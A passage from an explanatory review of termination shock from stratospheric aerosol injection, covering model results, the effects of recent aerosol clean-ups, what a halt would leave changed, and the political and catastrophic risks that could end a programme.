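| Matthews and Caldeira | Business as usual, sun dimmed | Peak | Up to 4 °C per decade |
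| Ross and Matthews | Mid-range, all human forcing masked for 40 years | First decade | 1.3 °C |
| Ross and Matthews | The same | Second decade | 0.33 °C |
| Brovkin and colleagues | 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon, halt in 2300 | A few decades | 4 °C in total |
| Jones and colleagues | Carbon dioxide up 1% a year for 50 years | First decade | About 1.2 °C |
| McCusker and colleagues, full model | Very high, masked for 25 years | First 20 years | 1.16 °C per decade |
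| McCusker and colleagues, simple model | Very high, masked for 80 years | First few years | Almost 9 °C per decade |
| McCusker and colleagues, simple model | The same | First 20 years | 0.6 to 2 °C per decade |
| McCusker and colleagues, simple model | Strong emission cuts | First 20 years | Below 0.4 °C per decade |

The warming rates of almost 9 °C per decade and 0.6 to 2 °C per decade describe the same halt. A rate in degrees per decade should therefore be given with the number of years it covers.

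Studies also compare the warming rate after termination with different baselines. Matthews and Caldeira found warming at up to 20 times the present rate, while Irvine (2012) found up to five times the maximum rate under business as usual. These results don't necessarily conflict. Under business as usual, the world would be warming faster by mid-century than it is today, so the same shock would be a smaller multiple of that rate.

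The rest of the spread comes from the scenarios. Parker (2018) gives two conditions for a termination shock, heavy masking and a sudden end, and most of the early experiments took both to the extreme. The modellers let emissions continue, used a growing programme to mask all or most of the resulting warming for decades, then stopped it at once and never resumed it. Each of these choices raises the warming rate.

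It makes scientific sense to simulate a big, abrupt change because it stands out from the simulated weather, so a group can learn something from one or two computationally demanding runs. Jones and colleagues state that G2 is not a projection and that its purpose was to find out how far the models agree. It is therefore a mistake to present a number from such an experiment as a forecast.

Modellers have been moving towards milder scenarios. *G6-1.5K-SAI and G6sulfur* (Lee, Visioni and colleagues, 2026) presents GeoMIP's newest experiment, which uses SSP2-4.5, a middle-of-the-road emissions path. They consider it the closest of the standard scenarios to what governments have pledged for the near and medium term. Four models inject sulphur dioxide at about 21 km, at 30° north and 30° south, to hold warming near 1.5 °C. Injections run from 2035 to the end of 2084, when the data also end, so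 the experiment does not simulate termination. Lee and colleagues list a termination run among earlier SAI simulations with a range of temperature targets.

The effect of a halt at the end of 2084 can still be estimated roughly. The IPCC's central estimate for SSP2-4.5 implies about 2.6 °C of warming by then, so SAI would be masking about 1.1 °C. Lee and colleagues found that each million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year cools the planet by about 0.1 °C, so the programme would need around 11 million tonnes a year, more than half the amount Pinatubo released. If the gap then closed with an e-folding time of 6.3 to 8.3 years, 0.8 to 0.9 °C of the masked warming would return in the first decade. Over 20 years, this comes to about 0.5 °C per decade, plus any background warming still under way. McCusker and colleagues found 1.16 °C per decade in total.

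G4, the aerosol experiment that Jones and colleagues used as a check, supports the same conclusion. It also assumes moderate emissions, with a constant injection of 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. In HadGEM2-ES, the aerosol was masking about 1.2 °C of warming when injection ended. With that model's e-folding time of 8.3 years, about 70% of that warming, or 0.8 °C, would return in ten years.

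Moderate emissions therefore seem to cut the 20-year warming rate by about half. Even so, warming of 0.8 °C in a decade would be about four times the rate since 1975. Much stronger emission cuts, or a programme that masked only part of the warming, would be needed to keep warming near the recent rate. The four models also differ in climate sensitivity, so SAI has to mask more warming in some than in others, and a halt would cause a bigger shock in those models.

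### Sulphur that people have already stopped emitting

Nobody has ever stopped an SAI programme, but people have been cooling the planet by accident for more than a century. Burning coal and heavy oil releases sulphur dioxide, which forms reflective particles in the lower atmosphere. The IPCC's best estimate is that human aerosols of all kinds caused a forcing of about −1.1 W/m² in 2019, with a range of −1.7 to −0.4. Cleaning up the air removes part of this cooling, and two recent clean-ups were large enough for climate scientists to look for the resulting warming.

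The first of these losses was at sea. On 1 January 2020, the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, lowered the limit on sulphur in ships' fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%, and ships' sulphur dioxide emissions fell by about 80%. Most of the cooling from ship exhaust had come from its effect on clouds. Water condenses on the sulphate particles, so a polluted cloud contains more droplets, and smaller ones, than a clean cloud and reflects more sunlight. The brighter clouds often appear in satellite images as lines behind ships, and fewer of these lines appeared after 2020.

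*Abrupt reduction in shipping emission as an inadvertent geoengineering termination shock produces substantial radiative warming* (Yuan et al., 2024) estimated the forcing at +0.2 ± 0.11 W/m² averaged over the ocean, and concluded that this could at least double the rate of warming in the 2020s compared with the rate since 1980. Later debate has been more about that conclusion than about the forcing. *Has Reducing Ship Emissions Brought Forward Global Warming?* (Gettelman et al., 2024) found a similar forcing of +0.12 W/m² averaged over the whole globe. The ocean covers about 71% of the Earth, so the estimate by Yuan et al. is equivalent to about +0.14 W/m² globally.

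In the two-layer model, a forcing of 0.14 W/m² that appears all at once warms the surface by about 0.05 °C after five years and 0.07 °C after ten. Doubling a warming rate of about 0.2 °C per decade would require another 0.2 °C in ten years, roughly three times as much. A global forcing of 0.2 W/m² would eventually cause about that much warming, 0.18 °C, but only after centuries. The claimed doubling therefore looks too high, even if the forcing is right. Jordan and Henry (2024), in *IMO2020 Regulations Accelerate Global Warming by up to 3 Years in UKESM1*, used a full climate model and found about 0.05 °C of warming over the 2020s.

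An effect this small is very hard to find in the temperature record. The exceptional heat of 2023 seemed to fit a shipping shock, but an El Niño was also developing. The planet reflected unusually little sunlight that year, partly because it had fewer low clouds, and researchers still disagree about how much of this was due to cleaner fuel, natural variation and the response of clouds to warming.

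The second clean-up was on land, where China began cutting sulphur pollution steeply in the early 2010s, mainly to protect people's health. East Asian emissions fell by about three-quarters. Samset and colleagues (2025), in *East Asian aerosol cleanup has likely contributed to the recent acceleration in global warming*, simulated a reduction of that size in eight climate models and found that it warmed the planet by 0.07 ± 0.05 °C. They consider this enough to be a main driver of the faster global warming since about 2010. The simulations also produced warming in the North Pacific, downwind of China, where it has also been observed. Much of the large uncertainty in the estimate comes from clouds, which the models handle differently.

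Both cases support the idea that removing reflective particles exposes warming that greenhouse gases had already made likely. But "termination shock" is too strong a term for either, because the forcing from the shipping rule is about a twentieth of the 3 W/m² in the worked example, and the East Asian clean-up took years.

Ship and factory aerosols stay near their source and cool mostly by brightening clouds, while the stratospheric haze from an SAI programme would spread around the globe and reflect sunlight directly. Settling the dispute over how much clouds respond to ship exhaust would therefore help little in estimating how much forcing an SAI halt would unmask. When ships changed fuel, clouds lost their extra brightness almost at once, whereas most of the haze would remain for months after an SAI fleet was grounded.

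## What stopping restores and what it leaves changed

About two years after the last flight, the haze is gone and the stratosphere is much as it was before the programme. But the deep ocean takes centuries to adjust, carbon dioxide persists even longer, and extinct species never return. Calling SAI reversible therefore means little without specifying which part of the Earth system recovers, to what state, and how long that takes.

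The table shows what stopping restores and what it leaves changed for an example programme that holds warming at 1.5 °C for 40 years, while greenhouse gases build up enough to cause 3 °C, and then stops permanently. The example assumes for now that people would have emitted just as much without SAI.

| Component | Compared with the earlier state | Compared with the no-deployment path | Time involved |
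|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosol layer | The same | The same | One to two years |
| Ozone layer | Possibly thicker | About the same | A few years after the haze clears |
| Surface temperature | Well over 1 °C warmer | Slightly cooler | Most of the gap closes in ten years, the rest over centuries |
| Deep-ocean heat | More | Less | Centuries |
| Carbon dioxide in the air | Far more | Slightly less | Centuries to millennia |
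| Ocean acidity | Much higher | About the same at the surface | Millennia |
| Sea ice | Less | About the same | Years to decades |
| Ice sheets and sea level | Less ice, higher seas | Probably more ice and lower seas for a while | Centuries to millennia |
| Species | Fewer | Possibly fewer | Extinction is permanent |

Twenty years after the halt, the surface temperature had almost fully returned to the path it would have followed without deployment, but it had not returned at all to its earlier state.

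Ozone should recover soon after the haze clears. Ross and Matthews cite earlier work showing that sulphate injection could affect the ozone layer. Chlorine compounds react on the surface of the sulphate droplets and turn into forms that destroy ozone. Much of this chlorine came from refrigerants and spray-can propellants that governments began phasing out in the late 1980s, and the amount in the stratosphere is slowly falling. This decline might leave the ozone layer thicker after 40 years of SAI than it was at the start. Stopping SAI would not undo any extra skin cancers that thinner ozone had caused in the meantime.

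### Why the surface stays slightly cooler

The G2 experiment, which simulated 50 years of dimmed sunlight, is the best guide to how closely temperature returns to the path it would have followed without deployment. Jones and colleagues compared the G2 runs with undimmed runs over the final decade, 11 to 20 years after full sunlight returned. Ten of the 11 models were still cooler than in their comparison runs, by 0.01 to 0.37 °C, and one was 0.05 °C warmer. The average was 0.19 °C cooler. The comparison runs had warmed by about 1.9 °C by then, so the G2 runs had reached about nine-tenths of that warming. Rainfall was also slightly lower in the same ten models, by at most 0.024 mm a day. Some of these differences are too small to be statistically significant.

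Jones and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the heat that the ocean did not take up during the dimming, and the two-layer model gives a rough estimate of its size. With G2's forcing and the average constants from Geoffroy and colleagues, the deep ocean is 0.18 °C colder when dimming stops than it would have been without dimming, and the surface is 0.11 °C cooler than in the comparison run, averaged over the same final decade. About 0.03 °C of the surface difference is the end of the fast response and soon disappears. The other 0.08 °C belongs to the slow response and takes roughly 170 years to halve. The average shortfall in the full models is larger, perhaps because the two-layer model leaves out the water at middle depths, which takes decades to warm.

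A longer and larger programme seems to leave a bigger shortfall. In *Impact of idealized future stratospheric aerosol injection*, Tjiputra, Grini and Lee used the Norwegian model NorESM1-ME with very high emissions. They raised the amount of aerosol steadily from 2020 until it reached five times Pinatubo's in 2100, then removed it. After the rapid rebound, the planet was still roughly 0.5 °C cooler than in the run without SAI. Oddly, a close relative, NorESM1-M, was the one model that finished G2 slightly too warm, though the difference of 0.05 °C is small enough to be natural variation.

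The colder deep ocean is a lasting benefit of the programme because cold water expands less, so sea level rises less. But heat stored in the ocean makes it harder to return to an earlier temperature. *Kicking the Can Down the Road* (2024) compares simulated SAI programmes that start when the world reaches a target temperature with programmes that start later and cool the planet back to it. The delayed programmes needed about 20% more sulphur dioxide, even after surface temperatures had converged, probably because the ocean had absorbed heat during the delay.

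### What happens to the extra carbon

SAI would also change how much carbon dioxide stays in the air. The land and ocean take up more carbon dioxide as its concentration rises, because plants grow faster and more of the gas dissolves in seawater. Warming reduces this uptake, because microbes in warmer soil break down dead matter faster, some forests die back and warmer water holds less gas. When Matthews and Caldeira dimmed the sun in their model, the extra carbon dioxide still drove uptake but warming no longer suppressed it, so the carbon sinks grew stronger. Vaughan and Lenton (2012) describe the result as lower atmospheric carbon dioxide.

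When Matthews and Caldeira restored full sunlight, the warming returned and weakened the carbon sinks again. According to ClimateSight's summary, the land and ocean then released the extra carbon they had absorbed, which raised carbon dioxide levels. If so, the extra carbon storage lasts only about as long as the cooling, and its release adds to the warming of the termination shock.

Tjiputra and colleagues found a weaker effect on land. In their model, a shortage of nitrogen limited the extra plant growth. Temperate forests, grasslands and shrublands took up more carbon, but the land as a whole responded weakly. The ocean took up nearly 10% more carbon than in the run without SAI, with the largest increase in the North Atlantic. Carbon dioxide in 2100 was about 15 parts per million (ppm) lower as a result.

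After the halt, the carbon in living plants returned to the level in the run without SAI, but soil carbon stayed high, so some of the extra carbon can remain stored after the programme ends. The benefit is modest because emissions this high would bring carbon dioxide to roughly 1,000 ppm, and at that level a reduction of 15 ppm lowers the temperature by less than 0.1 °C.

A haze might also help plants by scattering sunlight onto leaves that would otherwise be in shade. *Natural analogs for geoengineering suggest modest radiative plant gains* (2026) estimates that the change in light under SAI would raise photosynthesis by about 2% at most of the sites studied. Even this increase could matter, because the land sink is the small difference between two large flows, photosynthesis and respiration. In an earlier estimate of the effect of air pollution, a 1% increase in photosynthesis enlarged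 the land sink by 24%. The gain may fade as the larger stock of plants and soil carbon releases more carbon dioxide. After a halt, the light would return to normal within two years, but the extra plant matter would keep decaying.

### The same temperature with a more acidic ocean

Neither running SAI nor stopping it changes ocean acidity much. Brovkin and colleagues simulated two ways of limiting warming to 2 °C. In one, people cut emissions, and by 2300 the air contained 487 ppm of carbon dioxide and the surface ocean had a pH of 7.97. In the other, people burned 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon and relied on SAI, and the figures for the same year were 1,852 ppm and 7.45. A lower pH means more acidic water, and because the scale is logarithmic, the second ocean had more than three times the concentration of hydrogen ions. This would make it harder for corals, shellfish and other animals to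 build shells or skeletons from calcium carbonate.

The amount of SAI hardly affected ocean acidity. When Brovkin and colleagues used enough aerosol to cancel all the warming, surface pH in 2300 was only 0.02 higher than when they allowed 4 °C of warming. The acidity also lasts far longer than any plausible programme. In the simulation that held warming at 2 °C with SAI, the air still contained 894 ppm of carbon dioxide in the year 10,000.

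SAI could worsen acidification in some deep water. Tjiputra and colleagues found that SAI changed North Atlantic circulation, which sped up acidification at depth and spread it over a wider area. Deep water can take centuries to return to the surface, so stopping SAI would probably not reverse this quickly.

### Ice that regrows and ice that does not

Sea ice follows temperature fairly closely. In G2, its area stayed roughly constant during the dimming and fell towards the level of the comparison runs once the dimming ended. If the world cooled again, most of the ice would grow back within years or decades.

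*Kicking the Can Down the Road* reports that permafrost lost during a delay can refreeze once SAI cools the planet. The carbon dioxide and methane that escaped from the thawed soil do not automatically return to it, although extra plant growth elsewhere may offset some of the loss. The paper also warns that any part of the Antarctic ice sheet lost during the delay would not return, even though the surrounding ocean could cool back to the target temperature. Warm water can remove part of an ice sheet much faster than snow can build it up, which takes thousands of years.

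A programme that kept the ice sheets cool for 40 years would delay some of this loss. Melting would speed up after a halt, but the halted world should still have more ice and lower seas for some time than a world with the same emissions and no deployment. It would still lose the ice later if the temperature stayed near 3 °C.

### Species that cannot keep up

For plants and animals, the speed of warming can matter as much as the final temperature. Ecologists measure their exposure with climate velocity, the speed at which a species would have to move to stay at the same temperature:

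$$\text{climate velocity} = \frac{\text{warming per year}}{\text{change in temperature per kilometre}}$$

If a plain warms by 0.05 °C a year and is 0.01 °C cooler with every kilometre north, its climate velocity is 5 km a year. The velocity would be much lower on a steep mountain, because temperature drops a lot over a short climb. Velocities are often highest in the tropics, where a species may have to travel a long way to find slightly cooler conditions.

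A team of ecologists and climate scientists used three runs from each of four climate models to calculate climate velocities in G4, the GeoMIP aerosol experiment with moderate emissions. The simulated injections began in 2020 and stopped abruptly in 2070, and the velocities cover the next ten years.

The median climate velocity after the halt was 10.4 km a year on land, more than four times the speed for 1960 to 2014, and 12.8 km a year in the ocean, more than six times the speed for that period. Both are nearly three times the speeds projected for the same emissions without SAI. Species have shifted their ranges by only about 1.7 km a year in response to recent warming, averaged over groups such as birds, fish and mammals.

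The areas with the most species were among the most exposed. In tropical marine hotspots, median climate velocities exceeded 38 km a year. In the richest areas for mammals, the median was 9.8 km a year, which is faster than 93% of the mammal species in a broad sample typically spread and faster than most of them can spread at all. Amphibians may be at greater risk, because they disperse poorly and their hotspots had the highest velocities on land. On 29% of the world's land, temperature and rainfall zones also moved in sharply different directions, at least twice as fast as usual, so a species that depended on both could not follow both.

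These velocities do not predict how many species would die out. Ten-year trends vary a good deal with El Niño, although the team estimated a 90% chance that velocity on land in a ten-year period without SAI would be lower than the median after the halt. The team's grid cells, about 110 km across at the equator, were too coarse to show cool valleys and shaded slopes where a population might survive. Species that tolerate a wide range of temperatures may not need to move.

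*Speed of environmental change frames relative ecological risk* (Hueholt, Barnes and colleagues, 2024) examined the start of a programme instead of the end. It measured climate speeds over 20 years in ten existing simulations of each future scenario. When SAI began in 2035 and held warming near 1.5 °C, the median speeds were statistically indistinguishable from those of the thousand years before 1850. When it began ten years later and cooled the planet to a slightly lower target, 66% of the land had speeds above 2 km a year, compared with 61% without SAI. More than a third of the ocean had speeds above 10 km a year.

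These speeds are not directly comparable with the G4 figures, because an average over 20 years smooths out fast changes that an average over ten would show. But Hueholt and colleagues show that SAI can protect or endanger species, depending on how fast it changes the temperature. Restarting a large programme a decade after a halt would therefore be a poor way to undo the damage, because species that had begun moving towards the poles would face rapid cooling and extinct species would not come back.

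A species could survive if SAI were never deployed but die out if SAI were deployed and then stopped, even if the final temperature were the same. Suppose a plant lives in a band of suitable climate 60 km wide and can spread 4 km a year. Warming of 1 °C moves the band 150 km north. If the warming takes 40 years, the band moves 3.75 km a year and the plant keeps up. If SAI masks the same 1 °C and then stops, about 0.8 °C returns in ten years and the band moves 120 km. The plant has spread only 40 km by then, so its northern edge is still 20 km short of the new band. If the plant cannot survive outside the band, it dies out.

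The temperature may later settle and land to the north may suit a plant, but the plant cannot grow there if no seeds are left. Local losses are sometimes reversible, because a population elsewhere can recolonise the area or people can bring in animals and seeds. Cooling the planet does not bring back a species whose last population has died.

### Whether SAI would raise emissions

If emissions were equal, the surface would be slightly cooler after SAI stopped than if it had never been deployed, but there would probably be fewer species. The surface could instead be warmer if SAI had led people to emit more. Jones and colleagues call this moral hazard, the possibility that people might no longer see warming as a problem and so do little to cut greenhouse gases. *Proposed solutions to anthropogenic climate change*, a literature review, lists it among the criticisms of geoengineering.

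Economic reasoning gives some support to the worry that SAI would weaken efforts to cut emissions. If SAI reduces the damage from each additional tonne of carbon dioxide, a government that weighs costs against benefits has less reason to pay for cutting that tonne. Companies that sell fossil fuels would also have a new argument for delaying cuts. This is plausible, but nobody has been able to observe how a government behaves once SAI is working.

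Evidence from individuals suggests the opposite. In a German experiment with more than 650 participants, people who learned about SAI bought more carbon offsets than those who did not, apparently because the idea alarmed them. SAI also does not address ocean acidification, so governments would still have a reason to cut emissions. But hearing about a frightening proposal is very different from living for decades with a programme that keeps temperatures down, and private purchases are weak evidence of how ministers or oil companies would respond. Whether deployment would slow emissions cuts remains uncertain, but the possibility seems too plausible to leave out of any comparison with the no-deployment path.

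A moderate increase in emissions would be enough to cancel the small temperature benefit. By the IPCC's central estimate, every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45 °C. The average shortfall of 0.19 °C in G2 therefore equals the warming from about 420 billion tonnes, or ten years of emissions at today's rate. If SAI caused people to emit 20% more than that rate for 50 years, the extra warming would offset the shortfall. The shortfall would fade as the deep ocean gradually warmed, but much of the warming from the extra carbon dioxide would last for thousands of years.

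## What could end a programme, and how likely that is

Termination shock occurs only if SAI is masking a lot of warming, almost all of the injection stops, and nobody restarts it for many months. Simulations of a halt usually assume all three conditions, so they cannot show how likely a shock is. In *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, Parker and Irvine (2018) examined how an attack, a disaster or a political decision might end a programme, and concluded that a shock is much less likely than earlier work had assumed. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* (2026) notes continuing disagreement over how serious and how manageable a shock would be.

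Parker and Irvine suggest that the risk becomes appreciable once SAI masks a few tenths of a degree. Halting a programme that masks 0.4 °C would add about 0.2 °C of warming in ten years, roughly doubling the rate of warming since 1975.

Losing part of a programme is much less serious than losing all of it. Suppose five countries each supply a fifth of the aerosol in the programme that masks 3 W/m². If one drops out for good and the others carry on as before, the world warms by about 0.3 °C in ten years, compared with about 1.5 °C if all five stop. The remaining four could prevent that 0.3 °C by each injecting 25% more, but they would have to choose their injection sites carefully. Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, warn that a large temperature difference between the hemispheres can severely disrupt rainfall.

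### How long a restart can wait

The restart window is the time after an interruption when resuming SAI would still prevent appreciable warming. Parker and Irvine calculate that 98% of the aerosol would still be aloft after a week and 92% after a month, and that it would take more than eight months to fall by half. Because the surface also takes time to warm, they put the window at several months for SAI. The window would be shorter for marine cloud brightening, in which sea salt is sprayed into low clouds, because those particles last only days.

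The two-layer model gives an idea of what a late restart would cost. Suppose that the programme masking 3 W/m² stops for m years and then resumes at its old rate. The haze builds up again as gradually as it decayed. Because the equations are linear, the added warming after the restart is

$$T_m(t) = T(t) - T(t-m)$$

where T(t) is, as before, the added warming t years after a permanent halt, with the deep ocean's temperature held fixed.

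| Length of interruption | Haze lost by the restart | Added warming at the restart | Highest added warming | Added warming in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 0.01 °C | 0.06 °C | 0.01 °C |
| 6 months | 39% | 0.04 °C | 0.13 °C | 0.02 °C |
| 1 year | 63% | 0.14 °C | 0.25 °C | 0.05 °C |
| 2 years | 86% | 0.39 °C | 0.49 °C | 0.11 °C |
| Permanent | 100% | no restart | still rising in year 10 | 1.44 °C |

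There is no exact deadline for resuming flights. A three-month gap would be hard to detect in the temperature record, while a two-year gap would cause half a degree of warming before the haze recovered. The planet keeps warming for a year or more after flights resume, because the haze is still thin. A fleet with spare capacity could shorten this period by injecting more than usual at first.

Farley and colleagues (2024), in *Emulating inconsistencies in stratospheric aerosol injection*, simulated one-year and two-year interruptions of an existing SAI scenario, an abrupt permanent halt, and a ten-year phase-out. They used the results to train an emulator, a fast substitute for a climate model, which can estimate the global temperature for many other patterns of interruption. Reflective's *Climate response*, a page on open questions about SAI, draws on this emulator and describes interruptions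 as reversible with limited consequences if injections restart in a reasonable time. Work of this kind is fairly new. MacMartin, Visioni and colleagues (2022), in *Scenarios for modeling solar radiation modification*, complained that modellers chose their scenarios somewhat arbitrarily and called for simulations that cover risks such as interruption.

A country could restart a programme within a window of several months only if it had suitable aircraft, trained crews and a supply of sulphur ready before the interruption. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) cites an estimate that SAI would take roughly ten years to develop and deploy, so a country that knew how to build a fleet but had not built one could not restart in time.

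### Attacks, disasters and economic collapse

Terrorists or a hostile state might try to destroy the aircraft. Parker and Irvine estimate that producing more than 1 W/m² of cooling would take hundreds of aircraft, probably flying from many airfields around the world. An attacker would have to disable most of them at about the same time and then prevent anyone from repairing or replacing them for months. Posting guards like those at nuclear power stations, spreading the aircraft over more sites and keeping spares would make this harder. Parker and Irvine concede that a cyberattack might disable a whole system at once.

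A cyberattack seems more realistic than a raid on dozens of airfields. Tang and Kemp cite the ransomware attack that shut an American fuel pipeline in 2021 and a disgruntled former employee's attack on computer systems in Maroochy in 2000. An SAI programme would employ many people, some of whom might come to oppose it. But aircraft could fly again once engineers had cleaned or replaced the software, so an attack would have to do unusually lasting damage to keep them grounded beyond the restart window.

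A natural disaster or war confined to one region could ruin the country that runs the programme, but another country could take over if it had its own fleet. Parker and Irvine apply the same reasoning to an economic collapse. They assume $50 billion for the initial equipment and $12.5 billion a year in running costs, both at the top of the range of estimates at the time. The 20 largest economies then produced nearly $62 trillion a year, and their combined output would have to fall by more than 90%, to $5 trillion, before the equipment cost more than 1% of it. China or the United States could lose 70% of its output and still buy a new fleet by itself with less than 1% of what remained. For comparison, Europe's output fell by 13% during the First World War and the influenza pandemic that followed, by 8% in the Great Depression and by 21% in the Second World War.

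These figures make it very unlikely that a recession would end SAI by making it unaffordable. They are less informative about an economic collapse. A fleet needs fuel, spare parts, pilots and a working government, and a country that had lost 70% of its output might be unable to supply these at any price.

Even if governments could afford a restart, they might not carry one out. In *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, a reply to Parker and Irvine, the University of Exeter political theorist McKinnon observes that governments have long been able to afford measures against climate change that they have not taken. Tang and Kemp give the example of COVID-19 vaccines. By one estimate, another three billion doses would have cost $18 billion to $120 billion and brought benefits of $17.4 trillion, yet production remained far too low.

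Parker and Irvine anticipate this objection, replying that governments do protect systems whose failure would be dangerous. Countries keep spare power stations, and hospitals have backup generators. They say their argument requires only that governments avoid "wanton irrationality", not that they be perfectly rational. But they also cite the flooding of New Orleans and the Fukushima nuclear accident as cases where people took too few precautions, and call for research into when societies neglect such risks. SAI has one advantage over vaccines, because a state with a spare fleet could restart the programme alone, whereas vaccinating the world required many countries to cooperate.

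### Whether spare fleets would make a shock less likely

McKinnon's main complaint is that Parker and Irvine call their safeguards "relatively simple" even though they would require states and companies to trust one another for decades. Her paper's title refers to Dr Pangloss, the foolishly optimistic tutor in Voltaire's *Candide*, and to a journalist's nickname for a circle of prominent geoengineering researchers.

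She argues that spreading a programme over several countries may not protect it. If China makes the drones, Russia the nozzles, Iran the sulphur compounds and Canada the monitoring systems, then an earthquake in China or an attack in Canada could stop the whole programme. Spreading it out helps only if each site can keep working without the others. She adds that building a duplicate of every part would at least double the cost, and that the companies and governments involved would have to keep the copies compatible with the originals.

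Parker and Irvine suggest a simpler arrangement, in which one country or a small group holds a complete spare fleet. McKinnon thinks this could be worse than having no spare, because whoever operates the only working fleet has great power over everyone's climate. A country with a spare could gain that power by secretly wrecking the fleet in use and then stepping in as the rescuer. Its rivals would have the same reason to wreck its fleet, and all of them would have a reason to build more fleets.

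McKinnon is right that spare fleets could have military and political consequences, but these would not easily lead to a termination shock. A saboteur who wanted to control the programme would have good reason to restart it quickly. A shock would follow only if the sabotage went on until no working fleet remained, or if it led to a wider war. Some forms of backup also do not depend on trust. Parker and Irvine mention that the European Union, China and Russia built their own satellite navigation systems even though they could use the American one. Rivals might build separate SAI fleets for similar reasons, though they might then disagree about how much to cool the planet.

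McKinnon argues that nobody is entitled to plan on lasting cooperation, because the possible losses are enormous and would fall on people who had no part in the decision. She doesn't claim to know that events would go badly. Under the test she takes from the philosopher Henry Shue, people should ignore precise odds when a loss would be massive, the way it could come about is well understood, and the conditions for it are accumulating. In her paper, she argues that the mechanism is well understood but doesn't try to show that the conditions are accumulating, so the case for treating a shock as likely enough to rule out SAI remains incomplete. Her argument still gives planners a good reason not to count a spare fleet as a safeguard until they have settled who would control it.

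### When one disaster destroys every fleet

Spare fleets offer much less protection if the same event can disable all of them. Suppose that, in a given crisis, each of five countries has a 10% chance of being unable to restart SAI. If these failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If there is also a 1% chance that the crisis is a worldwide catastrophe that disables all five, the chance of total failure rises to about 1 in 100, and adding more countries barely reduces it. The numbers are invented, but they show why the critics concentrate on global catastrophes.

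Baum and colleagues describe a double catastrophe, in which a pandemic or nuclear war destroys society's ability to continue SAI and the survivors then face rapid warming. They think that if a broad coalition ran the programme, the first catastrophe would have to be larger than either world war to end it, because those wars left countries such as the United States with most of their industrial capacity.

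Their account of the aftermath centres on food. Survivors of a severe pandemic might live in isolated farming regions, with dwindling stocks of fuel and fertiliser. People have farmed by hand for most of history, so these shortages alone need not be fatal. But if the climate changed every few years, farmers might not know what to plant or have the right seed, and the scientists who could have advised them might be dead. Baum and colleagues say they cannot rule out human extinction. This reflects how little anyone knows, and they do not estimate the probability.

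After a nuclear war, soot from burning cities would at first add to the cooling from SAI. Once the soot and sulphate cleared, the survivors would face rapid warming after a severe cold spell. Tang and Kemp doubt that anyone would restart SAI during the cold years. Governments would be short of aircraft, preoccupied with food and unlikely to trust one another.

Tang and Kemp use the term latent risk for a danger that is dormant in normal times but becomes active in a crisis. They consider latent risk SAI's largest contribution to global catastrophic risk. Besides nuclear war and pandemics, they examine a solar storm at least as severe as the Carrington Event of 1859. Such a storm could damage power grids, satellites and aircraft electronics in many countries at once, with less than a day's warning, and the disruption could last for months or years. It would therefore threaten the main and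 spare fleets together.

Tang and Kemp call a termination shock "highly likely" after such a storm if SAI were masking enough warming. This seems too confident, since they also say that nobody had specifically studied how a storm would affect SAI. Engineers might protect some of the aircraft and ground equipment, though Tang and Kemp say current options are limited.

Parker and Irvine accept that a double catastrophe is possible but reply that people also depend on farming and health care, and that the failure of either after a global disaster would add greatly to the suffering. This is true, but people cannot give up farming, whereas they could avoid depending on SAI or keep that dependence small. Baum and colleagues concede that SAI might leave society stronger before the disaster and so better able to survive it. That partly determines whether the double catastrophe would be worse than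 the same disaster in a hotter world without SAI.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Tang and Kemp accept that protecting SAI from terrorists and ordinary natural disasters looks fairly straightforward, and that latent risk is a concern only for the greatest catastrophes and the largest programmes. Parker and Irvine do not extend their reassurance to global calamities. They still disagree about how much weight to give such calamities, and whether governments would behave sensibly in lesser ones.

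Who runs a programme also affects both how easily it could end and how severe the shock would be. A broad coalition would have money, expertise and few opponents, so its programme might last for decades and mask a great deal of warming. Only a huge disaster could end it, but the shock would then be severe. Baum and colleagues expect a programme run by one small country or a wealthy individual to be much more fragile. It would also be less likely to last long enough for a severe shock to become possible.

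### Ending a programme on purpose

Somebody could also end a programme deliberately. Parker and Irvine argue that to do so, opponents would need to win power at home, prefer an abrupt halt to a gradual phase-out or a different method of cooling, and be able to stop every other country from continuing. They compare this to a nuclear power station, where people who fought its construction would still want it shut down safely rather than left to melt down.

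The risk of a programme ending depends heavily on how many countries could run SAI. If one country had the only fleet, a single election or coup could end the programme. If several had fleets, a new government could withdraw its own aircraft, but the others could make up the loss. Baum and colleagues mention that a group morally opposed to SAI could gain control of it. They think this is less likely than a halt caused by a global catastrophe, but say it needs more research.

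A state harmed by bad weather might be harder to satisfy. Suppose the monsoon fails in India while other countries are running SAI. Climate models disagree about rainfall in much of the tropics, so scientists might not be able to say quickly whether SAI was to blame. The Indian government could demand an immediate halt, and other states would have to take any threat it made seriously because India has nuclear weapons.

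In reply to critics who raise this kind of case, Parker and Irvine argue that any side effect worse than termination shock would probably show up while the programme was still small, provided the operators increased it slowly and monitored the results. They also argue that the aggrieved state would have to impose the shock on the whole world, including itself, against the wishes of every country able to continue.

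Their first answer works better for a lasting side effect than for a single disaster. A severe drought can happen by chance in any year, however carefully the operators tested SAI, and an angry public may not wait for a study of its cause. The second answer is stronger, because a termination shock would also hurt the state demanding the stop. A threatened country might still ground its aircraft for a while. A short pause followed by negotiations would do little damage, but a confrontation that lasted a year or more would be dangerous.

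Parker and Irvine acknowledge that the difficulty of stopping SAI unilaterally, which protects the world from a sudden halt, could also lock it into a harmful programme. If a few powerful countries want to continue, people harmed by the side effects, especially poor people, may be unable to make them stop.

An opponent might try to cancel the cooling instead of grounding the aircraft. Researchers call this counter-geoengineering. A state might release a powerful greenhouse gas to offset the haze or, more speculatively, spread a substance that made the droplets clump together and fall out. *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) examines how feasible such measures would be. It also argues that because SAI appears so cheap, how much of it states used would depend largely on their view of the risks rather than on cost. States with different views could therefore want very different amounts of cooling,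 giving some a motive to interfere.

Removing the haze directly would be especially dangerous because it would shorten the restart window. In the 3 W/m² example, losing the aerosol all at once more than doubles the first year's warming. Adding a greenhouse gas would leave the haze in place but increase the warming if SAI later stopped. Threatening either might bring the operators to negotiate, so a state could gain from having the capability without using it.

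### Why nobody can give a yearly probability

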